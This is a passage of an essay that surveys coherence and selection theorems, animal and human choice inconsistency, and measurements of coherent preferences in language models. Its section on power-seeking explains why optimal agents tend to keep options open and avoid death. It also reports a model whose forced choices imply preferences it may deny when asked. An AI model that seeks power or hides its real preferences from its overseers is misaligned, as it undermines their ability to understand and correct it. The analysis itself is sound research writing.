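Training removes losses that lower the training score. If an agent that is learning to earn money often takes the taxi loop, training will probably stop it from doing so, even if the agent is still far from optimal. This requires only that training can reach the better behaviour and that the behaviour's advantage is large enough to stand out from the noise. Inferring coherence in all situations requires a much stronger premise, that training has produced near-optimal choices even in situations it rarely or never included. KataGo's blind spot shows how badly that premise can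 fail. Bales therefore claims only that an AI will be pushed towards approximating an expected-utility maximizer, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

Training may also favour complete preferences for a reason unrelated to money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. The paper considers this a basic flaw in current alignment methods, because forcing a rational person to choose can make them look error-prone. Researchers can also assume completeness by definition, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does when it defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive.

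Developers can also choose what kind of agent to train. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, describes an agent that copies a profit-maximizing trader whenever the trader's action is legal and otherwise makes no trade. The agent maximizes a utility function that depends on its own actions, and no money pump gives it a reason to break the law. The essay suggests that training such an agent might take about twice as much effort, since developers could first train the unrestricted trader and then train a second agent to imitate it within legal limits. That would not help if the first agent were already dangerous, and judging whether an action is legal would be harder than judging whether it made money. The essay concludes that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train, which are more competitive, and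 which would remain stable once AI systems do AI research.

The self-correction argument does not assume that the agent is near-optimal, because even a badly designed agent can notice that it has paid $150 to return to Berkeley. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for self-correction: the agent has to detect the incoherence, face a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority, be motivated by that risk to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. The third condition may not hold, since an agent that endorses each taxi ride might conclude that the whole trip was worth $150.

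An incoherent agent may even have reasons not to become coherent. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the AI has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

Competition, like Alchian's race between loafing runners, rewards being better than actual rivals. It therefore makes agents fully coherent only if incoherence does them enough harm and coherent rivals exist. Bales points to company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are transitive. Companies still use majority votes,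 presumably because these cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other benefits.

Someone can deliberately exploit such a loop only if they know about it and control the things the victim wants. Fraud, threats and better information also work against agents that satisfy every axiom, so an AI that trades shares may gain more from learning about companies than from removing its last inconsistencies. Finding good decision rules can also be computationally intractable. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of becoming fully immune to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits.

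Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee success in competition either. The axioms allow utility functions that do not make an agent's wealth grow fastest, so the overcautious investor in the betting example could satisfy them and still fall behind.

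## What near-optimal performance proves about an agent's internal structure

An agent can satisfy the axioms of expected utility and still perform badly. Some researchers therefore start by assuming that an agent performs well across a range of environments or goals, and try to prove what it must contain. It might need a memory, for example, or a world model, which is information that predicts what will happen after each possible action. John Wentworth calls such results selection theorems, because evolution, training and markets all tend to keep agents that perform well.

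Wentworth also counts coherence theorems as part of this programme, but notes in *Selection Theorems* that they are not directly about selection. They show that some other strategy beats an incoherent one, so, all else equal, selection would probably favour the other strategy. Theorems about world models leave a similar gap, since they assume good performance without explaining how the agent achieved it.

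### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result of this kind is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest such regulator always gives the same response to the same state, and they call this fixed rule a model of the system.

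The rule may contain almost no information about the system, because many states can share one response. Suppose a heater on its low setting keeps a well-insulated room at a constant temperature in any weather. The best regulator then always chooses "low", and by the theorem's definition this constant response is a model of the weather. A room that stays at exactly −10 °C also counts as perfectly regulated, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies.

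In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) proposed a stronger version, in which the regulator stores what it has observed and only later learns which of many goals to pursue. If the goals are varied enough, its memory must determine how probable each state of the system is. A regulator with one goal can ignore everything irrelevant to it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform a task with no apparent model.

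### Causal models and changed environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. A barometer usually falls before rain, so an agent can normally use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the agent will carry an umbrella unnecessarily unless it knows that the needle does not cause rain.

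In this setting, the agent observes some features of its environment and makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. Its utility depends on the environment and the decision. An intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule, such as forcing the needle down, and a mixture applies several interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which mixture applies. Its regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision, and the theorem assumes a limit on this regret for every mixture.

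Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including which variables cause which. This holds for almost all decision problems in which changes to the environment can change the best decision. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the variance of utility but never its average.

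The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that carrying an umbrella gains 1 unit of utility if it rains and loses 1 if it does not, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain is above one half. We force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.375, then

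p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret can be up to 0.01, the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.21. With a limit of 0.1, the range is 0.11 to 0.27. With a limit of 0.6, the agent could carry the umbrella in all of these tests, and we would learn only that p is at least 0.2.

In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

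### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An agent that has to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment needs less causal knowledge, but still needs a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The regret assumption is that for every goal of depth up to n,

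chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance.

With a δ of 0.5, for example, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or whether its preferences are coherent.

Suppose we want to know the probability p that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can flash a green light and then have the door open at most k times in ten attempts, or flash a red light and then have it open more than k times.
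2. Record which light it flashes first, which shows which option it is pursuing.
3. Repeat this for each k from 0 to 10, and divide the smallest k that produces a green light by ten.

If p is 0.3, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times. A perfect robot therefore switches to green at k = 3, and the estimate is 0.3. A robot with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The robot's first action is enough to make the estimate, so nobody has to watch it push the door.

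Repeating this for every action in every state recovers the whole world model. The error in each estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each attempt takes two subgoals and the light takes one, so N attempts have a depth of 2N + 1. The number of times the door opens has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). The regret assumption ensures that the robot switches within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average, and dividing by N gives the bound. For an event with a probability of one half, the largest possible errors are:

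| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.07 |

If the true value lies between 0 and 1, a guess of one half is never off by more than 0.5, so the entries above 0.5 guarantee nothing. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent must still have an accurate model if it does so on goals with 10,001 subgoals.

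But long goals usually increase regret too. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of breaking down on each attempt, while the best possible robot never breaks down. The guarantee is strongest at about 1,000 attempts, where the error is at most 0.03. At 10,000 attempts, the robot almost never finishes, so the bound is useless.

Rare events can also be missing from the model. An event with a 1% chance on each attempt has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 attempts, so even a perfect agent would flash green at k = 0, as it would if the event were impossible.

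An agent whose goals all concern only the next step does not need a world model. It can choose optimally by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely each action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract useful bounds on these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

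The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A printed table with the right action for every situation and goal would contain the same information. To find out whether a network plans, researchers still have to examine how it computes its choices.

### Randomness, limited observation and average regret

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that chooses between red and green by coin toss always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so with a higher limit the theorem would have to cover an agent that knows nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that randomize. With 50 attempts, an even chance and a δ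 of 0.4, the largest possible error is 0.18, compared with 0.09 for an agent that does not randomize.

The result also holds for agents that cannot see the true state of their environment, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. After its first action, the agent can do no better than move at random until the required states occur, so it needs to know the probabilities only to make its first choice. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. If goals referred only to what an agent can observe, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

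A limit on regret for every goal is a lot to ask of a real system. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average. The agent bets on whether an event will happen after a given series of actions. If its probability differs from one half by m, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For an event with a 75% chance, regret is two thirds of w, the rate of wrong bets, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 bets wrongly 15% of the time. If the chance is 51%, betting wrongly every time produces a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore know about events that are common in the tests and have chances far from even, but it may know little about the rest. Perfect bets at even odds still reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. To recover its probability, researchers also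 have to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

The same method shows when an agent needs memory. If two histories end with the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent that does not distinguish them must bet badly after at least one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that are not told which environment they are in. Suppose a robot always reaches the same junction, but has to turn left in one building and right in another. To perform near-optimally in both, it must reach the junction with a different memory in each building.

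How close to optimal a robot must be for the theorem to apply depends on how soon it reaches the choice. Suppose a wrong turn loses 10 points, and each step of delay makes points count 1% less. If the junction is 10 steps away, the theorem applies to robots that score within 4.5 points of the best possible. If it is 500 steps away, they must score within 0.03 points. Yamin and colleagues also show how to recover the environment's probabilities from memory, but they assume that the memory is already enough to predict the value of goals designed to test those probabilities, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

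A useful model can also be partial. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) used language models to predict the results of moving blocks on a table. A model restricted to relevant actions needed less search than a full model and led to higher rewards.

### Power-seeking

Other theorems concern what agents do rather than what they know. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. Suppose Pac-Man can die, or survive and end up in one of four other states, and the reward depends only on the final state. If we assign five different rewards to the five final states in every possible order, death gets the highest reward in a fifth of cases, so survival is optimal for the other four fifths of the reward functions.

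Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by the average best score an agent can get from there, across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a choice of three final states gives an average best score of 3/4, while a choice of two gives 2/3. But an action that leads to a state with more power is not always optimal more often, as counterexamples in the paper's appendix show.

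Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to near-optimal policies. In the example, an agent whose average score is at most 0.05 below the best possible still averages at least 0.70 with three options, which is more than any agent can average with two. If the agent may fall short by 0.1, it could average less with three options than with two.

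*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a rule might take a number from one to six, choose outcome A if the number is one, and choose B otherwise. It doesn't maximize anything, but it chooses B for five of the six numbers. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable. The paper proves that when one set of outcomes is sufficiently larger than another, retargetable rules choose from the larger set under most parameter settings. If staying alive leaves sufficiently more outcomes available than dying, most settings lead to survival.

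Turner has since warned against treating the theorem about optimal policies as evidence about trained systems, but still endorses the theorem about retargetability. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward changes a network's parameters during training, but that the trained network need not pursue reward as a goal. The optimal policy for a reward function may therefore tell us little about a network trained on that function.

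The retargetability theorem avoids this problem, but it counts parameter settings, not how likely training is to produce each one. Developers do not choose settings at random. If they reliably trained the rule with the number one, it would choose A every time. To apply the theorem to a real system, we would need to know which goals its training tends to produce.

### From low regret to coherent preferences

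A world model differs from a utility function because it predicts the results of actions without ranking them, so agents with different goals can use the same model. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, someone else supplies the agent's goal. For example, a self-driving taxi that always takes the best route to whichever city a passenger names has no regret, and its choices contain an accurate model of the roads. But when it has no passenger, its own preferences among three cities might still be cyclic, which would leave it open to a money pump.

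None of these theorems derives coherent preferences from low regret alone. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities, but from axioms about preferences. Richens and colleagues point out that such a theorem may assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so it does not show that the agent has learned anything about the world. Nayebi's bets against lotteries come closer to establishing beliefs, because an agent with low regret must choose as if it had roughly correct probabilities for the events in the test. But these bets do not restrict what the agent wants outside them.

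Low regret does limit incoherence when the score is a fixed utility function. Suppose each city has a fixed dollar value and each ride costs $50. Over a round trip through all three cities, the changes in value cancel out, so the agent loses $150, including at least $50 on one of the rides. An agent whose regret is always below $50 per choice therefore cannot complete the trip, but it might complete one with $1 rides. The argument also assumes the fixed scale of value that coherence theorems are meant to establish. A limit on average regret is weaker still, because the agent could make the whole trip in situations that are rare in testing, much as KataGo kept its blind spot for rings of stones.

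## How consistently animals, people and trained models choose

An agent can have low regret on a fixed score and still choose inconsistently, as long as the inconsistencies are rare or barely lower the score. We can find out how many remain only by measuring them. Animals are a good place to start, because natural selection has shaped their choices for far longer than anyone has trained a network.

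### Jays, hummingbirds and worms

In the autumn of 1997, the biologist Thomas Waite let 12 wild gray jays in Ontario collect raisins from wire-mesh tubes. The jays were storing food for winter, and going deeper into a tube probably felt more dangerous to them. Option a was one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, b was two raisins at 42 cm, and c was three raisins at 56 cm. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair:

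| Pair | Average share of choices for the nearer raisins |
|---|---|
| a or b | 71% |
| b or c | 82% |
| a or c | 48% |

If each option had a fixed value and the odds of choosing it were proportional to that value, the odds would multiply. The jays chose a over b by about 2.4 to 1 and b over c by about 4.6 to 1, so they should have chosen a over c by about 11 to 1, or 92% of the time. No jay showed a significant preference for a over c. Three jays chose c over a about two thirds of the time, which would complete a cycle, but these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The jays therefore seem to have had no fixed scale of value, but the experiment does not establish the cycle required for a money pump. They may have followed a simple rule, such as taking the safer food unless the other pile is much bigger.

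An inferior extra option can also change how animals choose between the original ones. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, offered 16 wild hummingbirds two kinds of artificial flower, one with strong nectar and one with more nectar. In another treatment they added a decoy that was worse than the strong flower in both respects. The last 100 choices in each treatment came out as follows:

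| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Energy gain, relative to the large flower | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 µl | 40% | 89% | 41% | 28% |
| Large | 45 µl | 30% | 100% | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 65% | – | 17% |

If the decoy had taken visits from the other two flowers in proportion to their popularity, the large flower would have kept 49% and the strong one 34%, but the strong flower lost more than its share. Seven birds chose one of the original flowers more often when the decoy was there. The researchers had predicted the opposite effect, because in people a decoy usually makes the option that beats it more popular.

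The decoy also had little effect on how much energy the birds got from the two original flowers. With or without it, the birds as a group ranked the flowers by how much energy they provided. With the decoy present, the large flower's share of visits to the original two rose by about seven percentage points. Since those two differ by only 11% in energy, this increased the birds' intake from them by less than 1%.

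In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith found that extra options also shift the preferences of these two species. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that this tiny worm preferred one smell to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. This cycle arises from how the smells affect each other's signals within single sensory neurons. However, the researchers found a reliable cycle only after trying many doses of the three chemicals.

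Many animals choose consistently when the options haven't been picked to make them inconsistent. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a cycle. Random choices would avoid a cycle three quarters of the time, but 36 is significantly more than the 30 expected by chance. A longer consistent ranking is stronger evidence, and *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites an experiment in which male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in a consistent order.

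Consistency may also depend on how much the choice matters. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports cycles in the food choices of a monkey that had eaten its fill, and more consistent choices in hungry monkeys. We would expect this if selection mainly removes mistakes that do serious harm.

### Choices that only look inconsistent

Someone who prefers soup to cake before dinner and cake to soup afterwards is not being inconsistent. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue that hunger could explain some of the results with decoys. Experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by eating, so the set of options can affect how hungry they are.

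Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained starlings to choose between a large, slow reward and a small, quick one, with one of two decoys present. One decoy provided more food than the other. Six starlings tended to prefer the large reward more strongly with the poorer decoy, although this difference just missed statistical significance. Another six received extra food to even out their total intake, and their preferences did not detectably depend on the decoy. Extra food without any decoy clearly changed the birds' preferences.

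The missing effect is weak evidence by itself because each group had only six birds, but the three results fit together well. The hummingbirds' decoy also provided less energy than the other flowers, so hunger may have affected their choices too. Hunger is a less likely explanation for Waite's jays, which carried the raisins away to store them.

An option can affect the best choice without being chosen. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, describe an animal that can feed in places with different amounts of food and danger. If a rich but dangerous place is nearby, the animal can feed somewhere safe but poor, because it can go to the dangerous place if it is about to starve. If the dangerous place disappears, the animal may have to take moderate risks now to build up its reserves. The best choice between two places then depends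 on whether a third is available, provided that places available now are likely to be available later.

Cycles can be optimal even for an animal whose needs never change. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, proved that this can happen to an animal that simply maximizes its rate of food intake. To see how future options can create a cycle, suppose a bird with nothing else to eat that morning finds two of these three fruits:

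| Fruit | Food | Time to eat it | Time until a rival takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 gram | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| B | 3 grams | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| C | 2 grams | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

If the bird finds A and B, it should eat A first and then B, which will still be there two minutes later. With either of the other pairs it has time for only one fruit, so it should eat B when it finds B and C, and C when it finds C and A. Each choice gives the bird the largest possible meal, but an observer who writes down only which fruit it eats first will conclude that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

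A University of Bristol summary of the research, *Natural selection can favor 'irrational' behavior* (2014), compares this to a developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be a better buy than house A if only those two are for sale, but a third house can make A the best buy because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

Fawcett and colleagues point out that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, including a single choice between rules that each cover all of an animal's decisions over its life. An animal whose rule maximizes fitness satisfies the axioms in that choice between rules, even if its separate choices seem to violate them. Coherence depends on what counts as an outcome, as Ngo argued about AI agents, and for the bird the outcome is the meal.

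### Bet-hedging

Selection can also favour individuals that sometimes take the worse option. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three quarters of seasons are sunny, and in those only the nests in the valley succeed. In the other quarter, rain floods the valley and only the nests on the plateau succeed.

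Suppose that each animal breeds once and that a successful nest produces three offspring. An animal in the valley can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, compared with 0.75 on the plateau. Yet a family that always nests in the valley dies out in the first rainy season, and its chance of lasting ten seasons is only 6%. If a share f of the family nests in the valley, the family multiplies by 3f in a sunny season and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Its typical growth per season is the geometric mean of these,

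(3f)^0.75 × (3(1 − f))^0.25,

which is highest when f is 0.75. The family then grows by about 71% per season. (Investors who follow the Kelly rule divide their money in the same way.)

A quarter of these animals nest on the plateau, although each could expect three times as many offspring in the valley. If an experimenter repeatedly offered them the same choice, they would seem to choose inconsistently. Mixing nest sites benefits the family only because all its nests have the same weather. If each nest had its own independent weather, a large family would do best to put every nest in the valley, and would grow by a factor of about 2.25.

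The same reasoning can favour false beliefs, or at least behaviour that seems to rest on them. Fawcett and colleagues consider an animal that has to survive many days before it can breed, in a place where predators are either common or rare throughout. For example, suppose both cases are equally likely and the animal has to survive 100 days:

| Behaviour | Daily survival, predators common | Daily survival, predators rare | Average daily survival | Chance of surviving 100 days |
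|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 99.5% | 94.75% | 30% |
| Bold | 85% | 99.9% | 92.45% | 45% |

A cautious animal is more likely to survive a randomly chosen day. But if predators are common, the animal will almost certainly die before it breeds, whatever it does. Selection therefore favours animals that behave as if predators were rare.

### Separating real errors from good rules

At least in the laboratory, animals sometimes make choices that get them less food. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between two options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. The starlings preferred the option with the lower probability if choosing it let them know straight away whether food was coming, although they could not use this information. The preference disappeared when the information came only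 just before the outcome.

In nature, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase. Suppose it takes two minutes to find prey and ten to complete a chase. A predator that succeeds half the time, but finds out only at the end, makes 2.5 catches an hour. One that succeeds only a fifth of the time, but recognises a hopeless chase immediately, makes three. In an experiment that forced it to wait out every failure, the second predator would make only one. So the starlings do choose wrongly in the experiment, but probably because they follow a rule that works well outside the laboratory.

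Such explanations are risky because a theorist can invent an environment that makes almost any choice beneficial, much as biologists can invent constraints that make any trait optimal. Waite showed that a jay trying to maximize its food intake could show cyclic preferences if it made some errors, but did not claim that the real jays' choices were adaptive. Fawcett and colleagues suggest comparing species. If these biases are adaptations to changing conditions, they should be strongest in animals whose food supply fluctuates most, such as those that live on fruit or nectar. Biologists do not yet have the data to test this properly.

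The worms' cycle seems harder to defend as an adaptation, since it depends on particular doses and on two signals interfering in one cell. Selection would do little to remove it if worms seldom meet that combination of smells. Long selection has therefore not produced a single fixed scale of value in these animals, but they don't necessarily choose badly. The clearest inconsistencies either do little harm or appear in situations that experimenters designed.

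### Inconsistent choices in people

People's best-known inconsistency is the Allais pattern, in which they give extra weight to certainty. In a 1979 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people about imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. Eighty percent preferred a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the same as the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so anyone who made both popular choices violated independence. Given the two percentages, at least 45% of the participants must have done so.

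In 2022, Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments on Allais's original version and called the finding fragile. The pattern was most likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical. Some people may have a good reason for choosing this way. Getting nothing might hurt more after turning down a certain prize than after losing a long shot, and if so, the two pairs of options do not have the same outcomes.

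Evidence that people's preferences go in circles is weaker. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Amos Tversky's 1969 study and argued that unambiguous evidence of such cycles was still lacking. One reason is that a person's ranking may change from day to day. Suppose you rank three restaurants in the order X, Y, Z on a third of days, Y, Z, X on another third, and Z, X, Y on the rest. You then choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two thirds of the time each, although your ranking is consistent every day.

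Any mixture of consistent rankings has to satisfy

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

The restaurants reach this limit exactly. The averages for Waite's jays give a left side of 1.05, slightly more than changing rankings alone can produce, but the excess is small enough to be chance. Such tests can also mislead when people make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Michael Birnbaum allowed for this in 2020 when he reanalysed the choices of 100 people among 11 sets of three options, and he found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the sets. Cycles in people therefore seem to be real but uncommon, even when researchers look for options that might produce them.

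### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can give a language model far more choices than they can give a jay. For *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones. The researchers asked about each selected pair several times in both orders and used the answers to estimate the probability that a model would choose each outcome.

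The team then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and chose these numbers to make the following formula fit the answers as well as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the better one 92% of the time. The better the formula fits the model's choices, the more the model resembles an agent with one scale of value and some random error.

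The fit improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss. The team could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

Mazeika's team also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election. But a small average error does not rule out the Allais pattern, which appears mainly when one option is certain. A direct test would offer the same pair of prizes twice,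 once with high probabilities and once with those probabilities cut to a quarter.

When the models could answer freely, for example about which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest ones named the option with the highest utility only slightly more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Its choices can therefore fit a utility function and still contradict what it says about its values.

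Larger models also discounted future money less like a standard utility maximizer. The team asked whether the models would prefer $1,000 now or some other amount later. In larger models, the answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better, in which a delay of t months divides the value of money by 1 + kt. If k is 0.25, $1,200 in a month is worth $960 now, so $1,000 now is the better choice. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth $282 and $250, so the $1,200 is better. An agent that always discounts like this would choose the $1,200 a year ahead, then pay to switch to the $1,000 when the time came. The team always offered one of the payments immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the models would reverse their choices in this way.

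### What forced choices can hide

Language models often favour an answer because of its position. *Utility Engineering* averages over both orders to deal with this, but averaging can make a model look more coherent than it is. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome exactly half the time, so the formula fits perfectly if all outcomes have the same utility. Yet anyone who controls the order can exploit this model. If it owns a kayak, they can list a canoe first and charge a dollar for the exchange, then list the kayak first and charge another dollar to trade back.

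The largest models clearly do not choose like this in general, since their preferences became more decisive as well as more consistent. But some of their close choices, where inconsistency is most likely, might depend on the order of the options. Randomly chosen outcomes often differ greatly in value, and a model can prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact without a precise scale. Waite, by contrast, offered the jays options in which more food always meant more danger. A comparable test for language models would use sets of outcomes with similar utilities.

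Forced choices also cannot distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. *Utility Engineering* treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model must answer "A" or "B" even if it can't compare the options. To tell indifference from a gap, researchers could adapt the test with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album by adding a small bonus to one of two options that a model chooses equally often.

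The wording of the question seems to matter less. The team varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and also put the question in the middle of a programming task. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, although a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if many choices between similarly valued outcomes change.

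### Errors that vary between attempts

Another way to measure coherence is to ask whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models each question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that picks the same wrong answer 30 times has zero incoherence, because all of its error is bias. Incoherence is high when the answers are spread around the right one, because most of the error is then variance.

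In their programming tests, the models' code either passes or fails each of a set of automatic checks. Suppose a model passes a check in a share q of its attempts, and a failure counts as an error of 1. The average error is 1 − q. The average result falls short of a pass by 1 − q, so the squared bias is (1 − q)², which leaves a variance of q(1 − q). Incoherence is therefore

q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q.

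When a model improves from passing this check half the time to passing it 90% of the time, its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. This can happen because incoherence describes the kind of errors that remain, not their number.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. In every case, the models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than the rest, though about equally accurate.

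This does not prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers grew, they seem to have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Both bias and variance fell, but bias fell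 faster, so incoherence rose.

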